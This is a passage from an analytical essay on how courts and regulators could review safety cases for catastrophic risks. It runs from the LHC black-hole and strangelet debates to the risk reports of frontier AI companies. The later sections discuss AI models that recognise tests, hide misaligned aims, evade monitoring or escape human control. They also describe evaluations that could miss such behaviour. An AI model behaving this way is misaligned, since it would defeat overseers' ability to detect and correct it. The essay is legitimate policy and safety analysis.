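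Even with most specialists on its side, the government could lose a case if it had made no assessment or had ignored a relevant disaster scenario. The lower courts looked specifically for such an omission and found none. A substantial group of specialists who had answered the majority's objections in published work could also create reasonable doubt, which this complainant failed to do.

German judges have also enforced the nuclear version of the standard. In June 2013 the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013) annulled a licence that the Federal Office for Radiation Protection had granted ten years earlier for a nuclear waste store. A judgment on nuclear storage by the Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2024) lists remote scenarios among its subjects, including the deliberate crash of an Airbus A380 and an attack with armour-piercing weapons. It also lists the executive's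 primary role in assessing risk and the court's duty to investigate.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht treated the LHC differently from Kalkar because nobody disputes that nuclear waste can kill, and the question in Kalkar was whether engineers could control an acknowledged danger. Nuclear law also requires an operator to satisfy a regulator before it can get a licence. The LHC needed no such licence for its collisions, so the German complainant had to demonstrate the danger herself. Practical exclusion is a much easier test for a government when a private citizen has to show that the government has failed it than for an operator that has to show it has passed.

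The complaint's focus on black holes also matters, because CERN had several arguments that these posed no danger. A complaint about strangelets could have quoted CERN's own report, in which the experts admitted they could not rigorously rule out a dangerous one. The government would then have had to explain why this was residual risk and not an apocalyptic event that experts "cannot completely exclude". It could have answered that a dangerous strangelet was extremely implausible and that the RHIC results made it more so. A court might well have accepted this, but it would have had to decide how much doubt is reasonable when an error could kill everyone.

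## How a judge could test a safety case without settling the physics

No court examined the safety case for the LHC, the documented argument that the machine was safe enough to run. In 2009 Johnson considered what might have happened if a plaintiff had got past the obstacles of standing and immunity and asked an American judge to stop the collider. He found that the judge's usual methods break down when the alleged harm is the end of the world, and he proposed examining the physicists and their working methods instead of the physics.

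### Why the usual legal tools fail

A preliminary injunction stops an activity until a full trial, which may be years away. A judge may hear the request as soon as ten days after the defendant learns of it. Under one common test, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that refusing the order would cause far more hardship than granting it.

Stopping the LHC would have idled thousands of people and postponed its discoveries for years. Suppose this hardship is worth $1 billion, roughly CERN's yearly budget, and that a pause would prevent the disaster. If the judge multiplies the loss by its probability, a pause is the better choice whenever

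probability > $1 billion / value of the loss

The threshold falls as the value of the loss rises:

| Value of everything lost | Basis | Probability above which a pause is better |
|---|---|---|
| $600 trillion | Posner's price for human extinction | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| $30 quadrillion | $5 million for each of six billion people | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| $3.87 × 10²⁴ | $129,000 for each year of life, with six billion people alive for five billion years | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
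| Unlimited | No price could compensate for the loss | Anything above zero |

If the possible loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite. Johnson points out that a judge could take Giddings and Mangano's conclusion, "no risk of any significance whatsoever", to mean either zero or something like one in a trillion. The choice between those readings therefore determines whether the expected loss is zero or infinite.

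The decision then depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge can't find that out by checking the calculations. John Ellis, a co-author of CERN's 2008 safety report, doubted that even well-educated physicists from other fields could follow Giddings and Mangano's paper.

The version of the test Johnson used may also be too generous to plaintiffs. In November 2008, in a dispute about navy sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A judge who applied that rule strictly would have refused to stop the LHC no matter how large the potential loss.

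American judges also screen expert witnesses. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, they have considered whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have scrutinized it and whether the field generally accepts it. Testability is hard to apply here, because only the destruction of the Earth could fully confirm the critics' theories, and years of safe running could not confirm CERN's. General acceptance favours CERN, but physicists would not have built the machine if most of them had shared the fear, and the plaintiffs' complaint is that the field has misjudged its own experiment.

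Scrutiny is more useful than Johnson allows. Specialists identified definite errors in Rössler's and Plaga's calculations, and a judge could ask both men to answer them. But screening experts only determines who may testify. A judge who excluded all untestable particle physics would end the case, because the critics rely on the same theories as CERN.

Cost-benefit analysis at least puts a price on the loss. For RHIC, Posner estimated research benefits of $2.1 billion over ten years and costs of $1.7 billion. He supposed a total chance of disaster of one in a million and discounted the loss to $500 trillion:

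$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (10⁻⁶ × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

On these figures RHIC was not worth running. But Posner admitted that he had "plucked" the value of the research "out of the air". Johnson raised the yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a profit of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling to allow for future lives, but including it still gives a profit of about $950 million.

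Posner chose $50,000 per life because people ask for little compensation when a risk is tiny. Johnson objected that someone who dies from eating a contaminated peach is equally dead whether the chance was one in three or one in a billion. He preferred the usual $5 million, which gives the $30 quadrillion in the table. He also noted that American negligence law compensates for such things as the family's losses and the victim's suffering before death, but not for death itself, so the legal loss might be zero if everyone died at once.

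### Judging the people and the process

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 because foam from its fuel tank had punctured its heat shield. The investigators wrote that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". A judge cannot recalculate how foam damages a wing, but can find out whether managers played down warnings to protect a launch schedule, because judges routinely question witnesses, order people to hand over documents and look for motives.

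Johnson suggested using these skills to investigate four ways a safety case could go wrong: the underlying theory might be defective, or the scientists might have made mistakes in their work, fooled themselves through credulity and neglect, or let bias and influence sway them. Any of these problems could amount to a "serious question" and justify an injunction.

### Defective theory

To assess the theory, a judge can ask how new it is, whether specialists are still disputing it and how long earlier assurances lasted. Johnson's best evidence is that physicists kept changing their main reason for dismissing black holes:

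| Year | Main reason for safety | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole | In 2001 theorists showed that the LHC could, if space has extra dimensions |
| 2003 | Black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation | In 2004 William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold called this "an open question" |
| 2008 | Black holes would grow too slowly, or the survival of white dwarfs rules them out | Plaga objected, and CERN kept the argument |

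Unruh's doubts mattered because he had helped develop the theory of evaporation. But he told the *New York Times* that the critics had missed his point, and that physics "would really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate.

CERN's defenders saw progress in the same history. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee wrote that the 2008 work added "further layers of safety" to the earlier ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* quotes Ellis telling an interviewer that the answer to each new speculation "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument".

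They are partly right. The 2008 report still expected black holes to decay, so Johnson goes too far when he says CERN had abandoned that argument. Reviewers should also replace doubtful arguments with better ones. It is more worrying that the physicists sounded equally sure each time. Even the 1999 report called a dangerous accelerator "a pipe dream", and new theory overtook that report within two years.

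A judge can also compare what scientists say in defence of an experiment with what they say elsewhere. Don Lincoln, a particle physicist, wrote in a book about the LHC that "we simply don't know how gravity works in the realm of the ultrasmall", and that the collider posed "precisely zero risk". Both statements can be true only if the safety argument does not depend on gravity at that scale, and a judge could ask an expert to show that it doesn't. The expert would have some difficulty doing this for the white-dwarf argument, because how a star stops a black hole depends partly on physics at very short range.

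### Faulty scientific work

A judge can ask whether anyone has checked the measurements behind a safety case without knowing any physics. Giddings and Mangano relied on eight white dwarfs, and Johnson found that they had cited a single 2007 paper for the data on five of them. If that paper is wrong, their argument rests on the other three stars. The astronomers who measured the stars did not know that anyone would use their results in a safety case, and they might have taken more care if they had.

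One suitable star might be enough, so losing five would not destroy the argument. Mangano told the Oxford conference in 2008 that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance of even one such star surviving would be below 10⁻⁴⁰. But he assumed that the theory and measurements were right.

Johnson argues that a judge deciding about a real danger has to allow for mistakes that nobody has found, even if it is fair among physicists to expect a critic who suspects a mistake to point it out. In 2007, for example, one of the LHC's magnets broke apart during a test. Fermilab had built the magnet, and its director wrote that his staff were "dumbfounded that we missed some very simple balance of forces", which four engineering reviews had also missed.

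Unanswered objections are another sign that a lay person can recognize. A judge could have required an answer to Plaga's point about lighter black holes, for example, without knowing whether he was right.

### Credulity and neglect

Physicists can fool themselves even in a calculation. Johnson describes a search for free quarks in which the results closely matched the electric charges theory predicted. The researchers repeated the analysis "blind", adding a random number to the data and removing it only at the end, and the match disappeared. Nobody can blind a safety review this way, because physicists reviewing their own laboratory's collider know which answer the laboratory wants.

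Jos Engelen, CERN's chief science officer, told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials were to say that the probability of disaster was zero, not that it was very small. The British astronomer Martin Rees had put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, but after Ellis contacted him, Rees stated that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports Ellis's comment that Rees had joined "the not-talking-about-probability mode".

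Engelen argued in his defence that quantum mechanics gives a tiny probability to almost anything, including a pen falling through a table, and that the public would misunderstand an admission that the risk was not exactly zero. He had some reason to worry, but the critics were relying on published theories, not on remote quantum possibilities like the falling pen.

Some of Johnson's other evidence is weak. In a talk to CERN staff in August 2008, Ellis asked anyone who believed that micro black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then joked about the laser pointer he was holding. Johnson thought the message to dissenters was clear, but the joke doesn't prove much. The instruction to say "zero" is better evidence because it shows how CERN wanted its officials to speak to the public.

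### Bias and influence

The reviewers' ties to CERN are Johnson's main evidence of bias. CERN also had a great deal at stake. It had told the American government that the LHC was of "vital importance" for the laboratory's future. A court could investigate further than an outside scholar by reading internal messages and questioning physicists under oath about any doubts they had kept to themselves.

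Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), acknowledged in CERN's favour that anyone, not just the journal's referees, could read and criticize Giddings and Mangano's paper online, and that particle physicists elsewhere raised little or no objection. He gave this little weight because he thought the whole field had a stake in the matter. But if agreement among physicists can never count for CERN, a judge has no way to tell a sound consensus from a self-interested one.

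In 2009 Johnson thought his four questions looked "unpromising for CERN". He also thought a disaster was very unlikely and took no position on whether a judge should stop the machine.

### Arvidsson's test and who would apply it

Arvidsson's 2023 doctoral thesis developed Johnson's approach into a test that does not depend on a request for an injunction. The reviewer asks whether a risk assessment is currently as reliable as it should be, and looks for weaknesses in the science and in the people and organizations behind it. For practical reasons, Arvidsson does not have the reviewer estimate the probability of disaster or choose between rival theories. A reviewer who tries to validate the science will probably have to rely on the experts under review, and one who insists on a probability may have to dismiss the danger as speculative if nobody has calculated one.

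The words "at present" allow the verdict to change. An assessment of strangelets might have failed the test in 1999 and passed in 2008, after RHIC's results supported the theory behind it. A failure would show where the assessment needs more work, but it would not automatically ban the project.

Arvidsson considers courts, an existing international organization and a new international agency as possible reviewers. Courts can already compel people to give evidence, but CERN's immunity and American rules on standing kept them from reviewing the LHC's safety. An existing organization would have staff and member states, but those states would have to give it the power to demand documents. A new agency could have that power from the start, if the governments that pay for risky experiments agreed to create one.

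Johnson prefers courts. He had criticized American law in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* for largely leaving government agencies to judge the safety of their own research. In 2021 he argued that where uncertainty dominates, generalist judges can decide better than scientists and other specialists. He reasoned that nobody can calculate such a risk rigorously, so the decision has to be qualitative, and judges have practice in weighing qualitative evidence. He added fraud and faked results to his list of things to check.

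His argument is strongest against an agency that runs or funds the experiment. A separate regulator would not have that conflict of interest, and it could employ physicists and follow a project from the first designs. A judge has to wait until someone sues, by which time the operator may have spent billions. Judges would still be useful for checking that the regulator had asked the right questions.

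### What process can and cannot show

Johnson himself worried that judges who halted every experiment they could not understand would become "marionettes" of frivolous objectors. The German constitutional court's standard for reasonable doubt would screen out most invented dangers, and a lay reviewer can check much of what it requires.

Delay has drawbacks even when an objection is reasonable, so a judge should ask what a pause would achieve. During the 14 months of repairs that began in 2008, an outside panel could have checked the white-dwarf data and answered Plaga without delaying the experiments.

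A more serious difficulty is that a bad review process does not make a machine dangerous. Johnson accepts this, writing that the unknown might turn out to be safe as well as dangerous. Suppose a judge finds the reviewing so poor that the chance of an unsound safety argument rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If an unsound argument would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the risk rises from one in ten million to one in a million. If it would leave only a one in a trillion chance, the risk remains negligible. Johnson's questions help a judge estimate the chance that the argument is unsound, but they are almost no help in estimating how dangerous the machine would be in that case, for which the judge needs a specialist.

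Nearly every frontier experiment also involves new theory, few qualified experts and people who badly want it to go ahead. If those features were enough for an injunction, judges would have to stop nearly all such experiments. The questions are better suited to finding what an operator should fix before the experiment starts.

### Questions for a lay reviewer

A judge, regulator or member of a governing council could ask:

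- What must be true for the safety argument to work, and which parts has nobody tested?
- How new is the theory, and are specialists still disputing it?
- Has the operator changed its reasons for safety? If so, did it become any less confident when an earlier reason failed?
- How many independent measurements and calculations support the conclusion, and who outside the team has repeated them?
- Which substantial objections has the operator not answered?
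- If the main argument is wrong, what else would prevent a disaster? The reviewer will need a specialist with no stake in the project to help judge the reply.
- Who chose the safety reviewers, and what would they lose if the project stopped?
- Could the reviewers have recommended a delay, and did their work change anything?
- What probability of disaster would they accept, and did they name it before seeing the result?
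- Do the scientists sound as certain in internal messages and technical papers as they do in press releases?
- Have the critics explained how the harm would happen, and have they replied to attempts to refute them?
- What could people learn during a pause, how long would it take, and what would it cost?

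## Trying to produce an equivalent safety case for advanced AI

A judge or regulator can ask those questions only of an operator that has a safety case. CERN's physicists built theirs from a record of natural collisions, well-tested theory and calculated bounds on the risk, and every official reviewer agreed there was no danger. Companies that develop advanced AI have no comparable record and no accepted way to calculate a bound, and some of their own senior researchers think the danger is large.

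Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad routes to an AI disaster. People could use very capable AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure, or AI systems could escape human control. Loss of control resembles the collider fears more closely because nobody would intend the harm. Researchers usually trace it to misalignment, in which an AI model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

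### A record of weaker systems

The cosmic-ray argument works because nature has produced harmless collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's. Nothing in nature is equivalent to an AI system that outperforms people at nearly everything. AI Impacts points out that no human has dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans, so there are no harmless encounters to cite as evidence of safety.

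The nearest substitute is experience with earlier, weaker models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used such evidence in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the AI company Anthropic that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This resembles citing the LHC's own clean record. By the 3/N rule, ten weeks without a major incident give almost no assurance about the next ten, and even less about a more capable successor.

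Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with the company's previous models as evidence of safety and lists ways this evidence could mislead. Models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers scale them up. A collider could also cross a threshold where new effects appear, but cosmic rays would already have crossed it. Models might also recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and a model that behaves well only because it has recognized a test leaves the same record as a safe one. Physicists assessing the collider did not have to consider whether strangelets would behave differently when observed.

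AI's safety record also includes failures. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a recent wave of incidents with misaligned models. None of these incidents came close to a global disaster, and according to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Small failures are useful because researchers can study and correct them, but they also show that misalignment occurs, whereas nobody has ever seen a strangelet or a micro black hole.

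### Theory without a calculation

Engineers can calculate the risk of a machine without a long operating record if they understand how it can fail. The American Reactor Safety Study did this for nuclear power in 1975. It started from a disaster such as damage to the reactor core, worked backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and calculated the overall risk from the probability of each fault.

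*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method doesn't transfer easily to AI. It requires engineers to list in advance the main ways a system can fail. But AI models work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but the paper found no consensus on what that is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of stable scientific agreement across the whole field.

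Researchers are trying to adapt the older methods. One proposal uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each step in a disaster depends on the steps before it. These suit cyberattacks, whose stages specialists know fairly well, but are harder to use for loss of control because experts have to supply most of the probabilities and may disagree about what the steps are.

Cotra, who works on evaluations at METR, thinks even a short-term bound is difficult. AI systems now help develop their successors, and nobody knows whether this will suddenly produce a system that could overpower a state or humanity. She also writes that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on them.

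Max Tegmark's proposal for a "Compton constant" would require companies to calculate the probability of losing control of advanced AI. His estimate in 2025 was about 90%. The name is slightly misleading, since Compton's three in a million was the highest risk he would accept, while Tegmark's constant is the risk itself. This requirement would make companies state their assumptions, which outsiders could then dispute. But without an agreed method, two competent teams could get very different answers, and a company would have reason to prefer the lower one.

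Physicists also had gaps in their theory, and Giddings and Mangano dealt with them by asking what would happen if black holes did not decay. The equivalent for AI would be an argument that a model is safe even if it is misaligned. The two obvious arguments are that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that people would detect and stop it. Companies use both, but both become less reliable as models improve.

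### What AI researchers think the risk is

CERN told its officials to describe the probability of disaster as zero. In September 2026, by contrast, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

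Other prominent figures gave similar numbers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as calling 10% "a not unreasonable estimate". He has elsewhere said 10% to 20%. Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

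Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers every such figure a wild guess but thinks an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. AI Impacts cites two researchers who call themselves AI optimists and put a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

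The table puts some of these figures on the same scale as the collider's, assuming a disaster would kill all eight billion people alive.

| Danger | Probability | Expected deaths | How people obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum bubble from RHIC | at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | at most 10⁻²⁶ or so | Count of natural collisions |
| Strangelets from RHIC | at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ | at most 160 | Rate of supernovae |
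| Any disaster from the LHC (Ord) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 8,000 to 800,000 | Judgement, allowing for argument error |
| AI takeover (two optimists) | about 1% | up to 80 million | Judgement |
| AI catastrophe (median researcher) | 5% to 10% | up to 400 to 800 million | Survey |
| AI extinction within ten years (Hubinger) | over 10% | over 800 million | Judgement |
| AI extinction (Hinton) | 10% to 20% | 800 million to 1.6 billion | "Gut feeling" |

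Hubinger's figure is about five million times the strangelet bound, but the bound is only an upper limit, and Hubinger was giving his actual opinion. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

The AI figures also don't all refer to the same event. Some people estimate the chance of extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. Only some specify a time period. An average of these figures would therefore have no clear meaning.

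Even a heavily discounted guess can matter at this size. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a 1% chance that Hubinger's judgement is right, and that otherwise the risk is zero:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is still eight million expected deaths, 50,000 times as many as the strangelet bound allowed. An error in the argument would also have a different effect here, because a guess of 10% could easily be too high or too low.

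The motives behind claims about risk are hard to judge. CERN's physicists needed the public to believe that the LHC was safe, so critics discounted their assurances. When Anthropic called its own product deadly, apparently against its interest, it was weeks away from selling shares at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Axios reports that some people saw the warning as marketing, since it implies that the product is extremely powerful. Marketing doesn't explain the views of Hinton, who doesn't work for Anthropic, or of the ordinary researchers in the survey.

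### Company reports in place of a safety case

AI companies have begun to publish documents that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" chance that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of the report's two internal reviewers.

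His later estimate of more than 10% doesn't contradict that finding, because the report covered models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, while his estimate covers everything that AI companies might build in the next decade. CERN's safety report covered a known machine for its whole planned life. But an AI company can show that each model is safe enough when it is released and still have no argument about the risk from later models.

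The 186-page August 2026 report covers the six months to July. According to its section on misalignment, Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do serious harm unnoticed. The section also claims that known misalignment should do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned anyway. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. It adds little assurance, because a misaligned model would be a poor judge of whether it was misaligned.

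Anthropic supports the claim about hidden misalignment with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately made the training process adversarial, analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. These are not independent, because if models can recognize tests and hide their aims, both the test results and much of the experience with earlier models would be misleading at once.

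Anthropic's main claims use words such as "unlikely" and "low", whereas the physicists could often calculate a number. A reader cannot tell whether "low" means something closer to a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone or a 1 in a billion chance, or whether Anthropic's staff would all choose the same number.

Anthropic does at least revise its ratings in response to bad news. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had had a gap for eleven months that the company had not noticed. This is a case of argument error in an AI company's risk assessment. CERN's statements, by comparison, became more confident at each stage of review.

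### METR's reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

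They thought the report itself was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the unpublished version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

This last doubt is especially damaging. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that the true risk is high. If it is low, Anthropic's methods will report "low" 90% of the time. If it is high, they will still report "low" 80% of the time. After a report of "low", the chance that the risk is high is

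(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

The report has hardly changed the reader's opinion. If the methods would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, the same finding would lower the chance that the risk is high to about 1%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a reviewer has to ask what the company would have reported if the danger had been real.

An argument from limited ability also stops holding as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning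 threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review, though it did neither. METR saw far more for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. By contrast, any physicist could check Giddings and Mangano's calculation.

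Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. CERN's reviewers had the same problem, but METR has been more critical than they were. In May 2026 it found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise it (METR, 2026), whereas CERN's Scientific Policy Committee had requested no corrections.

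### How much risk would be acceptable?

Industries that can kill bystanders often have numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. American regulators want failures that would bring down an airliner to happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain, a nuclear plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

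*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI in military and other safety-critical systems should meet numerical limits on risk. It cites Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed a ceiling of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person a year, about the risk people accept in daily life, and a design target of 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. He thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave the choice of limits to society. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of choosing their own, weaker limits and using an arms race and speculative fears of extinction to justify them.

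Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. The comparison below applies each limit to the risk of killing everyone, although regulators wrote these limits for much smaller accidents.

| Limit | Probability per year | Expected deaths per year | How far 1% exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear ceiling, also Starr's | 10⁻⁴ | 800,000 | 100 times |
| American aviation, applied to every hour of the year | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 70,000 | 1,100 times |
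| British nuclear, broadly acceptable | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 | 10,000 times |
| Starr's design target | 10⁻⁸ | 80 | a million times |
| Kent's limit, present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 | 10 trillion times |

If the true risk were anywhere near Hubinger's figure, AI would fail all of these limits, so the choice among them would hardly matter. That choice was decisive for RHIC, because its bound passed some limits and failed others. The dispute over AI is mainly about whether the estimate deserves any trust.

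Koessler and colleagues accept that limits on risk are better in principle, because they directly define how much harm is too much. But they think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a model, and that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They recommend using a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that requires stronger safeguards before work on the model continues.

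Capability thresholds rest on tests, which are easier to run than risk calculations. The German complainant wanted something similar for the LHC when she asked the court to limit it to energies that earlier machines had reached. But capability is only a rough proxy for risk, and nobody has shown that existing thresholds keep the risk acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests leaving a margin of safety by setting thresholds well below the dangerous level. That allows for some error in the tests, but someone still has to judge how large the margin should be.

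Companies can also change their thresholds. Sixteen of them promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the company had also dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show the risk was under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable in a field that changes this quickly, but Kent wanted limits agreed in advance so that nobody could adjust them after seeing the result.

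The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is unusual in having named the highest risk of extinction itself that he would accept. AI Impacts quotes him as writing that his limit "might be as high as" 2%, if in return we would "learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions". That limit rests on his personal view of what those answers are worth. AI Impacts calculates that a 2% risk amounts to about 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson's limit is nearly 7,000 times the one Compton reportedly set when he feared a Nazi victory, but it is below the 5% to 10% risk that the median AI researcher expected.

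### Do the benefits justify more risk?

Aaronson's reasoning is the cost-benefit method that Posner applied to RHIC. At the $6 million per life that American regulators then used, a 2% chance of killing everyone costs

0.02 × 8 billion × $6 million = $960 trillion

That is about eight years of the world's economic output. No physics experiment could plausibly be worth that much, but advanced AI might be if it cured most diseases or made everyone several times richer. About 60 million people die each year, so 160 million expected deaths is fewer than the number who die in three years. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and who expects AI to extend most of their lives by decades, could rationally accept a risk that would be absurd for a collider.

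There are good replies to this calculation. It leaves out future generations, and Kent thought that counting their loss might lower the limit on acceptable risk by a factor of ten million. The benefits also justify the risk only if they depend on taking it now. If ten more years of safety research could cut the risk from 2% to 1%, waiting would reduce expected deaths by 80 million, though people who might have been cured would die in the meantime. Many of the benefits may come from systems well short of superintelligence. Aaronson can accept a 2% risk for himself, but most of the people who would share it have never been asked.

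### Is the fear of AI like the fear of black holes?

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben compares the objection to the LHC, which he calls "almost laughable", with the warnings about AI from Elon Musk and the writer Sam Harris. He asks how probable the destruction of humanity must be before it outweighs any possible benefit. The title alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should decide how we live.

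Fears about the collider and about advanced AI are alike in some respects. Both concern an event that nobody has seen, and people have quoted probabilities for both with little basis, from Wagner's 50% to Yampolskiy's 99.99%. No experiment could prove either the collider or advanced AI safe without taking the risk.

AI researchers could be overestimating the dangers of AI, as biologists once overestimated the dangers of genetic engineering. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and feared they might create deadly germs. As AI Impacts recounts, a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a pause in some experiments, and researchers observed it. A 1975 conference let most of the work resume under strict guidelines, which the authorities relaxed as the experiments proved mostly safe. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated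 the risks".

Optimists can add that developers can correct AI systems, whereas nobody could correct a strangelet. A company can find a fault in a model, change the training and test again. Models also improve in steps, which is how Plaga wanted CERN to raise the LHC's energy. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, serious problems should appear first in systems too weak to do much damage.

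This is the best argument for expecting AI to turn out well, but it depends on the steps remaining small and the tests reliable. Anthropic's report lists sudden changes in ability and models' undetected awareness of being tested among its limitations, and METR's figures suggest that the steps are coming faster.

AI differs most from the black hole case in expert opinion. Hardly any specialists feared the LHC, and those who examined Rössler's and Plaga's calculations found definite errors. Many AI specialists do fear a catastrophe, and their critics have no calculation that shows they are wrong. LeCun's remark that a nuclear holocaust is more likely than an AI catastrophe doesn't put a useful upper limit on the risk, because the chance of nuclear war may be far higher than regulators would accept from a new technology.

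Berg's case also doesn't support continuing as before. He added that his committee "had no data as a basis for deciding" and that it had been sensible to be prudent. The biologists paused the riskiest experiments before they learned that their fears were exaggerated, and the pause did them little harm.

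## Who authorizes the risk from advanced AI, and who can challenge it

The biologists who paused their genetic experiments in the 1970s decided to do so among themselves, and AI companies also largely decide for themselves whether to go ahead. CERN, by contrast, is a treaty organization whose member states could have voted to stop the collider, although their Council only took note of the safety report. A private AI company answers to its directors, its investors and whatever laws apply to it.

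### Who can stop a model inside a company

The large developers have written safety frameworks that set out the dangerous abilities they test for, the safeguards they will add if a model has them, and who decides.

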